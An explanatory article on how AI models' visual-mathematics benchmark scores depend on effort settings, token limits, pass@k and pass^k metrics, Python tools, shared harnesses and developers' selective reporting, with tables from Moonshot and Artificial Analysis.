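Many current models have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much they write and check before answering. In the MMGist audit, raising this setting from low to high increased scores on science and mathematics questions by about ten points.

Companies choose their own names for effort levels. In Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models ran at "max" and GPT-5.5 ran at "xhigh". Two models at "max" may do very different amounts of work, so matching the labels doesn't make a comparison equal. Kimi K3 launched with only its maximum setting, but Moonshot planned to add lower ones, so a later score for "Kimi K3" could come from any setting.

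Token limits have grown along with effort. Moonshot let Kimi K2.6 use up to 98,304 tokens on visual tests, 48 times the limit Usman and colleagues set for their small models. In its guide, SGLang warns users not to set the limit too low for Kimi K2.6, because it is a reasoning model. Anyone who reran a 2026 model with a 2024 script could cut off many of its answers and conclude that the developer had exaggerated its scores.

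Evaluators also treat repeated attempts in different ways. Besides averaging them, they can count a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, which researchers call *pass@k*, or only if all k are correct, which they write as *pass^k*. For a model with probability p of solving a question on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model has an 80% chance of solving a problem on each of three independent attempts, its average score is 80%, but its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) is 99% and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^3) is 51%. Moonshot publishes both measures for Kimi K2.6 on Claw Eval, a test of AI agents, where pass@3 is 80.9% and pass^3 is 62.3%. In the Kimi K3 table, the MATH-Vision score is an average of three runs, but the score for ZeroBench, another visual test, is pass@5. Readers would have to notice that label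 to know that a ZeroBench problem counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

### Python and the picture

Some developers also let a model write and run Python code while solving a problem. Code does arithmetic without slips and can try thousands of cases, which helps with many competition puzzles. If the harness gives the code access to the picture, the code can also enlarge part of the image, such as a label too small to read, by cropping it.

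Moonshot's two tables give MATH-Vision scores with and without Python:

| Model | Without Python | With Python | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.2 | 84.6 | 13.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87.4 | 93.2 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7 | 97.1 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2 | 96.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.8 | 97.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94.8 | 98.6 | 3.8 |
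| Kimi K3 | 94.3 | 97.8 | 3.5 |

Python raises some models' scores more than others', enough to change their order. Claude Opus 4.8 trails GPT-5.5 by 5.5 points without Python but leads by 0.3 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Fable 5 by a point without Python but trails by 0.8 with it. When scores are this high, errors in the answer key could also decide the order, since Fable 5, at 98.6%, has only about 43 problems marked wrong.

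Some of the gain from Python may come from the larger token budget rather than the code. Kimi K2.6 can use up to 50 steps of up to 65,536 tokens each with Python, but only 98,304 tokens in total without it. A model with Python can therefore think for longer and check its work in stages. Separating the two effects would require a run with the larger budget and no code.

A score without tools is better evidence of what the model can see and work out unaided, while a score with tools is closer to how an engineer would use it. Both are valid, but they measure different things, so putting them in one column of a table is misleading.

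LLM Stats' *MathVision* page ranks Kimi K2.6 first among 26 models at 93.2%, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at 88.0%. Kimi K2.6 scored 93.2% with Python and 87.4% without it. The lower score would put it just behind Qwen3.6 Plus if Alibaba's score is also without tools. The page lists all 26 results as self-reported and has no column for tools. Such a page is useful for finding scores, but readers need the developer's report to interpret them.

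### VIALS-AA, a test with tools and prices

An independent evaluator can run every model through one setup and publish the details. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), published on November 6, is a good example, although it tests how well models read scientific images, not mathematics. A typical task is to find a numbered protein spot in a laboratory image and estimate its molecular weight from the scale at the side, which takes some of the same skill as reading a graph.

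Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave each model 161 tasks from a benchmark made by Handshake AI. Every model used the same open-source harness, which can run code and inspect images, and attempted each task three times. The score is pass^3, because a result that changes between runs is of little use in scientific work. Selected results are:

| Model and effort level | Score |
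|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (max) | 45% |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by 103 tasks to 101. With 161 tasks, each score has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so the top five are practically tied.

Using pass^3 lowers Kimi K3.1 Pro's score considerably. Kimi and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, so they would look equal under pass@3. Requiring three successes puts Kimi 18 points behind. Given these two figures, Kimi's average over all its attempts must be between about 55% and 65%, and Astra's between about 67% and 71%. Depending on the metric, a table could therefore show the same saved responses as a tie, a modest gap or a wide one.

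Artificial Analysis also records how the models used their tools. On the protein task, GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cropped the image, measured the scale, calculated the weight and answered correctly in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 answered incorrectly after 27 turns and 20 images, seemingly because it measured the position of the printed label instead of the spot. Across all the tasks, Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol for nearly the same score.

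The cost per task ranges from $0.02 for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $0.06, about a thirtieth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, and scores two points lower. These prices cover the models' own tokens but not the cost of the judge. They also depend on an assumption about how often each model can reuse stored input at a discount, so a user's bill could differ. Still, a ranking with prices shows how much more a buyer would pay for a slightly higher place, which the November 2025 table can't show.

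A model trained with tools that differ from those in a shared harness may do worse there than in its developer's product. Moonshot reports a small check of this for Kimi K3 on DeepSWE, a coding test. The model scored 67.5 in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 in the one used by the official leaderboard. The difference is negligible, but the check covers only one model on one test.

### Choosing what to publish

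Accurate scores can still mislead if a developer publishes only some of them. *Selective reporting* can mean choosing, after seeing the results, which benchmarks, settings or model version to report.

Moonshot's two tables include only one of the leaderboard's six tests, MATH-Vision, so they can't be used to calculate a six-test average for Kimi K3. The settings also vary. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, the K2.6 model card reports 39.8% without Python and 68.5% with it, while the K3 table reports only the score with Python. On the K2.6 launch page, Kimi likewise lists the MATH-Vision score with Python among the headline results and leaves the lower score, without Python, to the model card.

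An outsider who sees only the published rows can't tell whether a company left out a test to save space or to make its model look better. There may be harmless reasons for all of these choices. Moonshot labels the Python results clearly, and its K3 table shows two rivals ahead on MATH-Vision without tools, which a company intent on looking good would have left out.

Choosing between versions of a model is harder to detect. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented the practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but they studied the chatbot voting site Chatbot Arena, so their evidence about mathematics benchmarks is indirect. The site's operators let some developers test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth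 of the site's data, while 83 open models together had received about 30%.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed some of the study's facts and figures. It replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair for one to submit more than another. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models that the public couldn't use. But it accepted a recommendation to change how the site selects models for comparison.

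The reply is reasonable as a defence of equal access, but it doesn't remove the statistical problem. Among 27 equally good versions with independent chance errors, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Private testing does have a legitimate use, since some versions really are better and a developer has to choose one. On a voting site, new votes after the release can gradually correct a lucky early score, but a fixed benchmark has no new questions that could correct one.

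The repeated training runs in *TTRSD* give a rough estimate of how much visual mathematics scores vary by chance. If chance affects each test independently, the average over five of the leaderboard's six tests has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. A developer who trained ten equally good versions of a model and published the one with the highest average would gain about half a point from luck, slightly more than Seed1.5-VL's lead over GPT-5. The possible gain would be larger if the versions were trained on different data, because their scores would vary more. Readers could allow for this only if the developer stated how many versions it tested and how widely their scores varied.
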